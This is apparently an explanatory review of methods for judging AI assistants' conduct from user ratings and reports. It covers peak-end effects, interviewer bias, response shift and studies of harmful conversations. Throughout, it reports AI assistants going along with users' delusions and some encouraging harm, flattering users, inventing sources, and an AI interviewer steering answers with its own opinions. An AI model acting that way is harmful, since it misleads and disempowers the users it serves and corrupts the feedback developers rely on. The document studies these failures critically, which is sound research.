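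Nobody verified the accounts, and some writers may have borrowed their interpretation from news stories about similar cases, but at least some of the 102 accounts very likely describe something real. They are good evidence that some people develop delusions while using chatbots heavily, and that the chatbot sometimes goes along with those delusions. They also give developers a pattern to test for. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known, so a test using a single alarming message would probably miss much of what happened to them.

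The accounts cannot show how often this happens. Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT alone has 900 million users a week, and nobody knows how many people suffered similar harm without hearing of the form. The 55% is a share of the people who filled in the form. For the same reason, complaint counts are a poor way to rank products. ChatGPT was involved in 126 accounts and Claude in 7, but ChatGPT has far more users. The accounts also don't establish that chatbots caused the delusions, because becoming psychotic may itself lead someone to use a chatbot day and night.

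The dates are just as hard to interpret. Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update in April, which might partly explain the timing. But chatbot use was also growing, and a form that opened in August 2025 would tend to attract people with recent troubles.

The accounts from relatives and friends aren't user reports, since these people did not take part in the conversations. They are valuable because some users, such as those who are still deluded or have died, cannot report what happened to them. All eight accounts of recovery came from users themselves.

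| Feature of the account | Written by the user (95) | Written by someone else (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight into the illness | 22% | 60% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Some of these differences probably come from the questions. Relatives and friends had to say whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and whether they had called the AI conscious, alive or real. Their form had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% counts only people who volunteered the information. The last row may reflect what each group could see, because a mother may notice that her son no longer leaves his room without reading what the chatbot wrote to him.

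### When people answer

Someone who rates a whole conversation must combine many moments into one judgment, and people do not simply average them. In a 1996 study by the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up reported their pain throughout the procedure and judged it overall afterwards. Their later judgments reflected the pain at its worst and during the last three minutes, and depended little on how long the procedure had lasted. Psychologists call this the *peak-end rule*.

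Suppose one patient's pain, minute by minute, is 2, 5 and 8, and another's is 2, 5, 8, 5 and 2. The second patient has all the pain of the first and then more. But if patients remember a procedure by the average of its peak and final pain, the second should remember it as milder, because that average is 5 for the second patient and 8 for the first. Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later tested this in a randomized trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others.

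If people judge conversations in the same way, they will overrate an assistant that gives muddled advice for an hour and then closes with a warm, clear summary, and underrate one that is useful for an hour and then has to refuse a request. A company could also raise its ratings by improving only the last message.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides some evidence on whether users' ratings follow the start, the end or the average of a chatbot's behavior. In the study, 246 people read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would behave, chatted with it for ten minutes, and then rated it on six traits, including empathy and sycophancy. Half the chatbots were ordinary assistants and half were role-playing characters, all running on a small open model.

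The researchers also calculated a score for each trait from the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it prepares a reply. With ratings and scores both on a scale from −1 to 1, the error for each participant was

error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²).

The table gives the average errors from a first session, in which nobody saw the scores.

| Participants' ratings compared with | Ordinary assistant | Role-playing character |
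|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Average score over the conversation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Score at the end | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The ratings were furthest from the score at the end, so the study provides no evidence that the last moments dominate. The errors for the starting score and the average are nearly equal, so the study doesn't show which of the two people rely on more. The result for the end is also weaker than it looks, because the final score comes from a single turn and can jump with the user's last message. An average smooths out such jumps, so ratings could lie closer to it even if people gave extra weight to the end. The starting score has a different advantage, because participants had already read the instructions behind it and made a prediction. In a later session, one participant hardly changed their ratings after 13 turns of conversation.

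A more basic difficulty is that a chatbot's activations can differ from its conduct. One participant called a chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating, although its activation-based empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the largest possible miss, but they also note that the replies read as supportive, so the rating may have been right as a judgment of the chatbot's conduct. Activations might usefully reveal a tendency that has not yet appeared in the text, but users can only rate what they read.

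The study did not examine the worst moment. A better test would put the same bad reply near the start, in the middle or at the end of otherwise identical conversations and compare the ratings.

Researchers can rely less on memory by asking people how they feel at the time. In *experience sampling*, a phone prompts people several times a day to record their mood or what they are doing. In *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues, 2019), a chatbot did this with 39 people five times a day for a week. It responded to each answer from one group with sympathy or delight, and thanked the other group neutrally.

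People with the sympathetic chatbot reported a positive mood 81% of the time, compared with 69% in the other group. But on a standard questionnaire about mood over the past week, positive feelings did not change significantly more in one group than in the other. The sympathetic chatbot may have cheered people up briefly, or people may have given happier answers to a chatbot that seemed to care. With 39 participants, the study could also have missed a real effect on the weekly questionnaire. One participant also said that answering forced them to define an emotional state and then feel committed to it.

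Asking users the same day is better than asking later for finding out whether a reply felt dismissive, because they are less likely to have forgotten it or settled on an explanation. But harm like the tenant's lost rent can only be found by asking weeks later. By then some users have left the product, and others may judge by a different standard than they did at first, so a company that asks twice should keep both answers instead of treating the second as a correction of the first.

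### Who asks

According to *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999), people give more positive and less varied answers when interviewers ask about themselves than when a third party asks the same thing. Nass and his colleagues wanted to know whether people also do this with computers.

In an experiment by Nass and his colleagues, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Students rated it on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair", either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average score on the study's index was 5.6 when students answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on the other. Nass recalled in Communications of the ACM that participants in these experiments adamantly denied reacting socially to the computer. If that is right, asking users whether they were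 being polite would reveal little.

The original result came from only ten students in each group, and it failed to replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original procedure with 132 people in the Netherlands and found an average of 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers only while social behavior from computers was new. She also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, so the participants were polite to both.

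It is unclear which result applies to AI assistants. The desktop computer in these studies called itself "this computer" and showed no emotion, whereas an assistant uses fluent language, pays attention to the user and may speak aloud, all of which Nass expected to make people more polite. But Heyselaar expects the effect to disappear for chatbots as they become familiar, and the robot study *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people treated robots less considerately than humans. A company could find out for its own product by having the assistant ask half its users how it did and having an independent researcher ask the other half the same question.

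Politeness is one reason people give the answer they think the asker wants. Psychologists call cues that suggest such an answer *demand characteristics*. These cues can come from the question's wording, as in "Did the assistant fail to take your feelings seriously?", or from knowing who will read the answer. People who write to a support group for victims of chatbots know it collects accounts of harm, and customers who talk to the company that sells the assistant know it would prefer praise.

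People may be more open with a machine when talking about themselves. In experiments by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people did more to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *It's only a computer* (2014) argues that people are less afraid to disclose personal matters to a virtual interviewer. A user might find it easier to tell a chatbot than a person that he has become dependent on an AI companion. But the chatbot may be a poor choice of interviewer if his complaint is about the chatbot itself.

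### When the interviewer is a language model

Language models can interview thousands of people cheaply, which has started a debate in medicine about whether they could replace fixed patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs). In *A new generation of patient-reported outcome measures with large language models*, Terheyden, Pielka and colleagues (2025) propose that a model write open-ended questions to suit each patient and an algorithm turn the answers into a score. They expect this to reduce missing answers and cover what matters to the individual. They also want researchers to test such a measure against existing PROMs, partly because its questions would come from a prompt instead of directly from work with patients.

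In *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, Weinfurt and Reeve (2025) support the idea but describe a version closer to a traditional questionnaire. The model would be given the purpose of each question, talk with the patient until it had the information it needed, and then record an answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. If one patient takes "fatigue" to mean sleepiness and another weak legs, the model could clear this up instead of recording two numbers that look comparable but aren't.

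One objection to using a model as the interviewer is that a patient-reported outcome measure is supposed to record the patient's answer without anyone interpreting it. Weinfurt and Reeve reply that standard questionnaires also shape answers, through their wording and limited options. They do, but a questionnaire gives everyone the same wording, which anyone can inspect. If a model suggests to one angry user that she felt "a little let down" and asks another an open question, the difference between their scores may come from how the model asked. Weinfurt and Reeve also warn that a model could go off-script, and they recommend having a person watch a small pilot study. *Leveraging large language models in patient-reported outcome measure development* (Mara and Rybak, 2026) gives models the more limited role of helping people draft and refine questions under human supervision.

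Studies of interviews about AI suggest that the worry about going off-script is justified. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 students about their use of AI. It asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9%). It was told to ask one question at a time, but it asked several in 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question, and students often answered only the first.

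The interviewer also expressed opinions. When a student described how companies might use AI to train staff, it replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes", and only then asked about disadvantages. Praising someone for a detailed answer encourages them to go on, but agreeing with a view they are still forming can change it. This would be a serious flaw in an interview about whether an assistant behaved well, because the interviewer might talk a hesitant user into or out of a complaint.

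Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because no person was watching or judging them. One student admitted that they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper". Zhang and colleagues did not have a human conduct the same interview for comparison, and they regard their figures as describing one model at one point in time, so newer models may well probe better.

People can also enjoy an interview that produces little. Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, randomly assigned 399 employees of a technology company to one of three chatbots. One always asked the same follow-up questions, while the other two used GPT-3.5 to write new ones. On an 11-point scale, employees rated their satisfaction with the GPT-3.5 chatbots at 6.7 and 7.1 on average, compared with 5.2 for the chatbot with fixed questions.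 But researchers who read a sample of the interviews found no clear difference in how rich the answers were. Across all three chatbots, employees explained why they held a view in only 32% of the passages and supported it with a concrete example in 22%.

Interviewees may not notice bias either. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale. Those ratings are also user reports about an AI's conduct, so they need checking too. People who share an interviewer's opinion are probably the least likely to call it biased, and one of the chatbots that Cuevas and colleagues tested told an employee, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias".

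### Linking reports to transcripts

Interviews are easier to interpret if researchers can also see the conversations people are describing. Anthropic (2025) had a version of Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, and 65% described AI's main role as working with them rather than doing the task for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of Claude conversations, Claude worked with the user in this way on only 47% of tasks. People may overestimate how much they contribute. But the interviews and the conversations came from different groups of people, some interviewees may use other assistants, and users may rework an answer after the chat ends. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to compare each person's interview with their own conversations.

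Reading the conversation behind a user's rating requires more than permission to use a survey answer. Rating a reply as unhelpful reveals very little about the user, but the conversation may contain her diagnosis, her salary or an account of her marriage. Weinfurt and Reeve raise the same concern about interview transcripts, which can contain more personal details than a completed form. Anthropic's privacy notice for its interviewer allows the company to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. These summaries reveal less about each person than transcripts do, but they could not show whether an assistant gave a particular tenant the wrong notice period.

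Removing names protects people but makes their reports harder to check. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its accounts and gave the researchers no contact information, so they could not ask follow-up questions, confirm diagnoses or request the chats. A project that wanted transcripts would have to ask for them when people first submit their accounts, explain who will read them, and still accept complaints from people who decline to share them.

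Some users will refuse to let an auditor read their conversations, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who told the assistant that he wanted to die may mind much more than someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet. If only the spreadsheet users agree, the audited conversations will look safer than the rest. Researchers can at least compare the ratings given by users who agree and users who refuse, and they can offer narrower choices, such as sharing only the reply in question. But users can consent only for themselves. The tenant's contract also contains her landlord's name, address and bank details, and he never agreed to let anyone read it.

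## What if using an assistant changes the standard by which users judge it?

Suppose a company asks the same users the same question in January and June, and everyone answers both times. The two sets of scores may still not be comparable, because five months of using an assistant can change what people expect of assistants. A reply that seemed curt in January may seem normal in June. Researchers call this effect on scores a *response shift*, a term psychologists coined after evaluating a training course that seemed to have backfired.

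### The workshop that seemed to make people more dogmatic

*A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) summarizes five studies that the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues published in 1979. The first evaluated an Air Force workshop meant to make participants less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than they had before it. When the team interviewed them, they explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been to begin with.

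The team then repeated the study with two groups. One group rated how dogmatic they were before the workshop and again after it, and reported no change. The other group made both ratings at the end, judging how dogmatic they were now and how dogmatic they had been before the workshop. In that group, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. Both groups gave similar ratings for the present, so the difference came from how they rated the past.

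People who have taken a course may want to believe that it worked, so Howard's team also looked for changes that others could observe. In one study, students interviewed volunteer clients before and after a semester-long course in helping skills, and judges who rated the interviews found that the students had improved. The students' ratings of themselves at the end of the course showed the same improvement when compared with how they now rated themselves at the start, but not when compared with the ratings they had made at the start. In another study, women in groups meant to make them more assertive revised their view of their earlier selves, while women in a control group did not.

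Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, applied the idea to patients with chronic or life-threatening diseases, who sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. They defined response shift as a change in what a person's self-evaluation means. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, defined it instead as an effect that occurs whenever change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the observed change in scores. They treated the change in meaning as the cause of this gap, which researchers can look for in data.

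A gap can have other causes, such as a wish to please the researcher. In *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) therefore call a gap a response shift only if a change in meaning produced it. They also extend the idea from people's judgments of themselves to their judgments of other people and of objects, such as works of art. It applies just as easily to users' judgments of an assistant.

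Whether there is a response shift depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose an assistant's curt refusals upset a woman in January but no longer bother her in June, so she gives "I felt dismissed" a lower score. If researchers want to know how she feels, the score is right, because she does feel less dismissed. But if they treat it as evidence of the assistant's conduct, they will conclude that the assistant has become more polite, even though its refusals are just as curt.

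### Three ways a standard can change

*Recalibration* is a change in a respondent's internal standard, so that the same number no longer means the same thing. Vanier and colleagues imagine someone who rates his chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After experiencing the pain of a kidney stone, he rates the same back pain as 3. Users of assistants could recalibrate too. A lawyer whose assistant once invented a court case may afterwards find a wrong date barely misleading. A student used to an assistant that praises every question may find a polite, neutral assistant cold.

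*Reprioritization* is a change in how much the parts of a construct matter to someone. After a car crash that permanently limits someone's movement, relationships may come to matter more for their quality of life than physical ability. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of patients on sick leave who attach little importance to their poor concentration until they return to work. An accountant might at first judge an assistant mainly by its speed, then care far more about accuracy after it gets a client's tax bill wrong. Her overall rating could fall even if the assistant had been making such mistakes all along.

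*Reconceptualization* is a change in how a respondent defines the thing being measured. Carlier and colleagues suggest that a patient may come to think of poor sleep as part of his depression only after treatment. Similarly, a user might at first think that an assistant misleads her only when it says something false, then read about sycophancy and start to count undeserved praise too. She would then report being misled more often by the same assistant, and she may well be right.

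### Asking again about the past

Howard's method of having people re-rate an earlier state is now called the *then-test*. Suppose a user rates "I felt misled" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and gives a 3 in both week 1 and week 8. In week 8 the researchers also ask her to rate week 1 again, and she gives it a 1.

raw change = 3 − 3 = 0

change by her present standard = 3 − 1 = +2

recalibration = 1 − 3 = −2

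The raw change is the sum of the other two. If we take her answers at face value, the assistant misleads her more than it used to, but she has become more tolerant by the same amount, so her score has stayed at 3. A company with only the two original scores would think nothing had changed.

But she may have forgotten week 1. Perhaps the assistant gave her the wrong time for a train and she was furious, but two months later she remembers only that it was fun to talk to. In the helping-skills study, Howard's team checked for faulty memory by asking students to recall their original ratings. Their recollections were almost identical to the originals and clearly different from their re-ratings, so they had not just forgotten. Sprangers and colleagues doubt that this check is sound in general, because people whose standard has changed may be unable to reproduce answers they gave under the old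 one. That would make a failed check hard to interpret, but Howard's students passed.

She may also have worked out her answer instead of remembering it. According to the *implicit theory of change*, people recall a past state by starting from the present and adjusting for how they think they have changed. Vanier and colleagues note that people who wrongly expect to have gained a skill will believe they used to be worse at it. If the user has read that the company is cutting costs, she may assume that its assistant was more honest in week 1, and the 1 would reflect her reading rather than her standards. The same objection applies to the Air Force workshop, since people expect a course on dogmatism to make them less dogmatic. It is less convincing for the helping-skills course, where judges also saw the improvement.

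Sprangers and colleagues suggest including a control group where possible and interviewing some respondents about why their two answers differ. Researchers can also word the answer options explicitly, which *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found helped to reduce response shift. Vanier and colleagues similarly expect the most trouble from questions that people answer by their own criteria. A user who rates "I felt misled" from 1 to 5 has to decide what a 3 means. She has much less to decide if the statement is "It told me something I later found to be false", which is another reason to ask about events as well as feelings.

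### Looking for the shift in the answers themselves

Frans Oort proposed a statistical method in 2005 that does not require anyone to remember anything. It fits the factor model used in testing questionnaires to the answers from each occasion:

*x* = τ + Λξ + δ

Here *x* is the list of answers, ξ (xi) is the level of each construct behind them, and δ (delta) is what is left over, including random error. As before, τ contains the starting points and Λ (capital lambda) contains the loadings. If the assistant misleads people more, ξ should change and everything else should stay the same. If something else changes, measurement invariance has failed over time, and there may have been a response shift. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, explain which change indicates which kind of response shift.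 The examples in the table are invented.

| What changes | Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A starting point in τ | Recalibration, the same for everyone | Users who are misled to the same degree now score it a point lower |
| The variance of δ | Recalibration that differs between people | Some users become more tolerant and others stricter |
| The size of a loading in Λ | Reprioritization | Wrong facts count for more in users' overall ratings of honesty |
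| A loading that was zero no longer is, or the reverse | Reconceptualization | Flattery starts to count as misleading |

Suppose users answer three questions about being misled, each with a loading of 1. Between week 1 and week 8, the average level ξ rises from 2 to 4. The average answers to two of the questions also rise by 2, but the average for "I felt misled" stays at 3. The starting point for that question must therefore be 1 in week 1 (3 = 1 + 1 × 2) and −1 in week 8 (3 = −1 + 1 × 4). This drop of 2 is the same recalibration as in the then-test.

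The calculation works only because the other two questions kept their starting points. If users had become equally tolerant on all three questions, the averages would have stayed the same, and the model would have shown neither a response shift nor a change in the assistant. So the method can detect users becoming more forgiving about one thing, but not about everything.

It can also find shifts that aren't there. Sprangers and colleagues warn that a model with the wrong structure, or missing answers, can produce the same pattern as a real shift. Missing answers are a particular worry with assistants because users who feel misled can leave.

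Carlier and colleagues used this approach on answers from 206 Dutch psychiatric outpatients, who filled in a symptom questionnaire twice, about 19 weeks apart on average. They found reconceptualization in questions about mood and reprioritization in questions about physical and cognitive problems, but no recalibration. However, the seven-scale structure they started from fitted the answers poorly on both occasions, so some of the shifts may have come from the model and not from the patients. Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can prove by itself that a change in meaning was the cause.

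### Rating the same transcript twice

A more direct approach is to have people judge something that stays the same. Health researchers write *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented states of health, and ask respondents to rate the same vignettes each time they are surveyed. If a respondent's rating changes, their standard has probably changed, because the vignette has not. Sprangers and colleagues warn that the ratings can change for irrelevant reasons if the vignettes describe states the respondents know nothing about.

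Researchers who study assistants can use saved transcripts as their vignettes. Unlike a vignette that summarizes an illness, a transcript contains every word the assistant wrote. Auditors can establish in advance what is wrong with each transcript, and the user can read the same transcripts in week 1 and week 8. Suppose she rates how misleading the assistant is in five of them, again from 1 to 5.

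| Saved transcript | Her rating in week 1 | Her rating in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the answer is correct and says how sure it is | 1 | 1 |
| B: the answer is correct but sounds too sure | 2 | 1 |
| C: the answer leaves out an important exception | 3 | 1 |
| D: the answer invents a source | 4 | 2 |
| E: the answer gives the wrong legal deadline | 5 | 3 |

In week 8 she also gives her own latest conversation a 3, the same rating she gave in week 1. But the table shows that a 3 now means a conversation as bad as transcript E, which she would once have given a 5. Someone who had only her ratings of her own conversations would have missed this change.

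A user who re-reads and re-rates her own conversation from week 1 doesn't have to rely on memory, but her rating may change because of something she has learned since. The tenant who received the wrong notice period might have given that conversation a 1 on the day and a 5 after losing a month's rent. Her standard could be the same, with the rating changing only because she found out the answer was wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by having users rate other people's transcripts and telling them the relevant facts both times.

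Asking a user to rate the same transcripts repeatedly also has drawbacks. She may remember her earlier ratings and repeat them to be consistent, or skim a transcript she has already read. Reading about someone else's missed legal deadline is also very different from missing your own. Researchers could reduce the first two problems by preparing several transcripts that auditors consider equally bad and showing different ones each time.

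To find out whether the assistant caused the change, researchers would also need people who did not use it to rate the same transcripts at the same times. If they assigned people to the two groups at random and only the users became more lenient, the assistant would be the likely cause. If both groups became more lenient, the cause might be the news or practice at rating transcripts.

### How common and how large are response shifts?

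Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 quantitative studies of response shift in health, and 130 of them (87%) detected response shift. But only 793 (16%) of the 4,868 possible effects the studies tested were response shifts.

The 87% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average study tested about 32 effects. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, a study of 32 effects would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm even if no respondent's standard had changed. The 16% is better evidence, because it is about three times the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

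The median size of recalibration effects was usually between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the medians for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15. Even these medians may be too high, because Sawatzky and colleagues could calculate sizes for only 1,130 of the effects, and nearly half of those were detected shifts, compared with 16% of all effects.

On an SF-36 scale with a standard deviation of 10, a recalibration of that size would be 2 or 3 points. That is too small to notice in one patient but large enough to distort the average of a hundred. It is also about as large as many of the improvements researchers hope to measure. Carlier's outpatients improved by 0.14 to 0.36 standard deviations on the seven symptom scales, so a typical recalibration could have hidden much of the improvement or made it look about twice as large.

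Some researchers interview respondents, because statistics reveal little about what goes on in their minds. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 interview studies of patients with conditions such as cancer, stroke and kidney failure. In all 14, the researchers inferred that response shift had occurred. This is not surprising, because the review included only studies designed to examine it. In 10 of the studies, the researchers also mentioned other possible explanations, such as faulty recall.

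The interviews are more useful for showing how standards change. In one study of stem cell transplant recipients, 15 patients (54%) had revised what they considered a good quality of life, and some called theirs "good for their age". The priorities of 16 patients (57%) had changed. Family and friends mattered more than before, and money and a tidy home mattered less.

In another study, men who had been treated for prostate cancer readily described sexual and urinary problems when asked about them. But they ignored these problems when rating their general health, because they did not consider them part of health. Users might likewise see flattery as separate from honesty. They might say an assistant is honest, and mention its constant compliments only if asked about them.

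Many patients could not explain whether or how their standards had changed. Most of the transplant patients did not clearly indicate whether they now defined quality of life differently, and researchers studying stroke patients found signs of response shift in only 13 of 46 interviews. Users who have slowly got used to an assistant may find it just as difficult to say whether their standards have changed.

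### Have the standards of AI users changed?

Two studies followed people's opinions of AI as they used it. Both found that answers changed, but neither tested for response shift.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a stranger. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned people to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

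Among people who got an AI, those who had wanted one found it more empathetic than those who had wanted a human. But when the researchers had a language model score the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups. So people rated similar conduct differently depending on what they had wanted beforehand. This is good evidence that ratings do not depend on conduct alone, but the comparison is between different people, so it does not show that anyone's standard changed.

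In the experiments, people also rated an AI's emotional support about one point higher on a 7-point scale after talking to it than they had before. But the earlier rating was a prediction and the later one described an actual conversation, so most likely the AI was better than they had expected.

In the longer study, which the team ran with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a human.

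| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before and after | Would choose a human: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Because topics were randomly assigned, the personal conversations probably caused much of the difference between the groups. The main reason for caution is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so people who disliked talking to ChatGPT every day may be missing. Shi and colleagues also recorded only whom participants said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

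This looks more like a real change than a response shift. The question was about preferences, so the simplest explanation for a different answer is that participants' preferences changed. Their standards may have changed as well. Someone who has spent a month with a chatbot that always has time and asks another question may find a friend uncaring for changing the subject after five minutes. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants to judge the same friend, or better, the same written conversation with a friend, before and after using the chatbot.

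Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, come a little closer to studying the standard itself. They recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI and had them talk to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. Participants rated first their own companions and then Study Bot on the same 22 measures, such as the chatbot's intelligence and how attached they felt to it.

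Participants who had rated their own companion highly tended to rate Study Bot highly too. In the first week they rated it almost exactly as intelligent as their companion. They rated it 0.81 points lower than their companion in the second week, 0.48 lower in the third and 0.24 lower in the fourth. Ratings on 16 of the 22 measures followed roughly this pattern, moving away from the ratings of people's own companions and then back towards them.

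A changing standard could explain this. Perhaps people first judged Study Bot favorably because of their experience with another chatbot, then compared the two more critically, and finally got used to it. But Study Bot's behavior probably changed too, because from the second session it received the participant's earlier conversations and could refer to them. Only 84 of the 110 people took part in the last week, and those who disliked it may have been more likely to leave. Hwang and colleagues think that participants were forming a relationship with it, which would be a real change. If participants had also rated a few fixed transcripts each week, it would be easier to tell these explanations apart.

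Whichever explanation is right, the similarity between the ratings in the first week suggests that people bring expectations from one assistant to the next. A company may therefore get different ratings for the same assistant depending on which products its new users had before.

### When is a new standard a better one?

Howard's team treated participants' later standard as the better one. That makes sense for a course, because the people who took it should understand dogmatism better by the end. *Back to the future* (2020) notes that scores can fall after a program even though participants' understanding or abilities have increased. An assistant's users can also learn in a way that lowers their ratings. Someone who has caught an assistant inventing three references is right to be suspicious of the fourth, and the developer should not dismiss a resulting fall in her ratings as a measurement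 problem.

But people can also lower their standards without learning anything. Vanier and colleagues mention *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to fit the options they have. The usual example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox then reports that he is satisfied with his diet, we shouldn't conclude that he would not benefit from grapes.

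Adapting is often sensible. Some of the dialysis patients in the interview studies had come to see life on dialysis as worth living, and judged their quality of life by that new standard. They could not get their old lives back, and it would be perverse to tell them they ought to be more disappointed. But adapting can also hide a problem that someone could fix. If patients get used to waiting six hours in an emergency room, their ratings of the hospital may recover even though the wait is no shorter. Likewise, if a man stops expecting his chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something, and starts rating it as honest, the company's score improves even though the chatbot is no better.

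An assistant may also have helped create the standard by which its user judges it. Suppose a writer shows every draft to an assistant that always praises her. After a year she may hear ordinary criticism as hostility, so when she tries a more candid assistant, she rates it as rude. She is reporting her feelings honestly and accurately, but using the first assistant has led her to prefer it. A developer that trained on her ratings would be rewarding the first assistant partly for how it had changed her.

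The then-test tries to solve this by applying one standard to both dates. For the user whose score stayed at 3, the choice of standard makes no difference. Her conversations went from 1 to 3 by her week 8 standard and from 3 to 5 by her week 1 standard, so they got worse by 2 points either way. With reprioritization, however, whether the assistant improved at all can depend on which standard we choose.

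Suppose the speed of the accountant's assistant rises from 2 to 4 out of 5, while its accuracy falls from 4 to 3. At first, speed makes up 70% of her overall judgment and accuracy 30%, but later speed makes up 20% and accuracy 80%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her old priorities | 2.6 | 3.7 | +1.1 |
| By her new priorities | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| What she actually reported | 2.6 | 3.2 | +0.6 |

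Her reported scores suggest that the assistant improved, but by her present priorities it got worse. No statistical method can determine which priorities are right. In her case the new ones seem better, because she adopted them after learning how serious an error could be. If she had instead stopped caring about accuracy because the assistant was so quick and pleasant, we should trust her old priorities more.

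Fixed transcripts can help show which kind of change has occurred. A user who has learned something should become better at telling good transcripts from bad ones. The user in the earlier table became worse at it. In week 1 she gave all five transcripts different scores, but in week 8 she gave A, B and C the same score. She might say, perhaps rightly, that B's overconfidence never mattered, but it is harder to defend giving a correct answer the same score as one that leaves out an important exception.

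Researchers could also let people try the alternative. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people tended to choose whichever partner they had just talked to, perhaps because they had learned something about that partner. For instance, people who talked to a stranger found strangers less judgmental than they had expected. If learning explains their choices, people who try both an AI and a stranger should end up with similar preferences whichever comes first. If they stay attached to whichever they talked to most, habit would be a better explanation.

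Researchers could show a user her old and new ratings, explain how the assistant behaved in between, and ask which standard she now accepts. If she rejects the new one, that is a strong reason not to rely on it. Her approval is weaker evidence, because the conversations that changed her standard may also have changed what she approves of. A control group of people who never used the assistant would avoid that problem, but it may become hard to find people who aren't already used to another assistant.

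## Do users give lower ratings to conversations that harm them?

A user whose standards have slipped may praise an assistant that serves her badly. To find out how often users praise conversations that harm them, researchers need to judge the conversations separately from users' ratings. Several studies published in 2026 do this. One uses real ratings from a chat product, and the others use assistants that researchers instructed to flatter, contradict or manipulate people.

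### Half a million rated conversations

When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the text of the conversation along with the rating. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used these conversations to test whether people give lower ratings when a conversation could leave them *disempowered*. In the paper's sense, people are disempowered if their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values.

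Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulating her. If it agrees after hearing only her side, she may end up with a false picture of him, which the team calls *reality distortion*. If it tells her to put protecting herself before talking to him, and she adopts that priority though it isn't really hers, that is *value judgment distortion*. If it drafts an angry message to him and she sends it unchanged, though it isn't what she would have wanted to say, that is *action distortion*.

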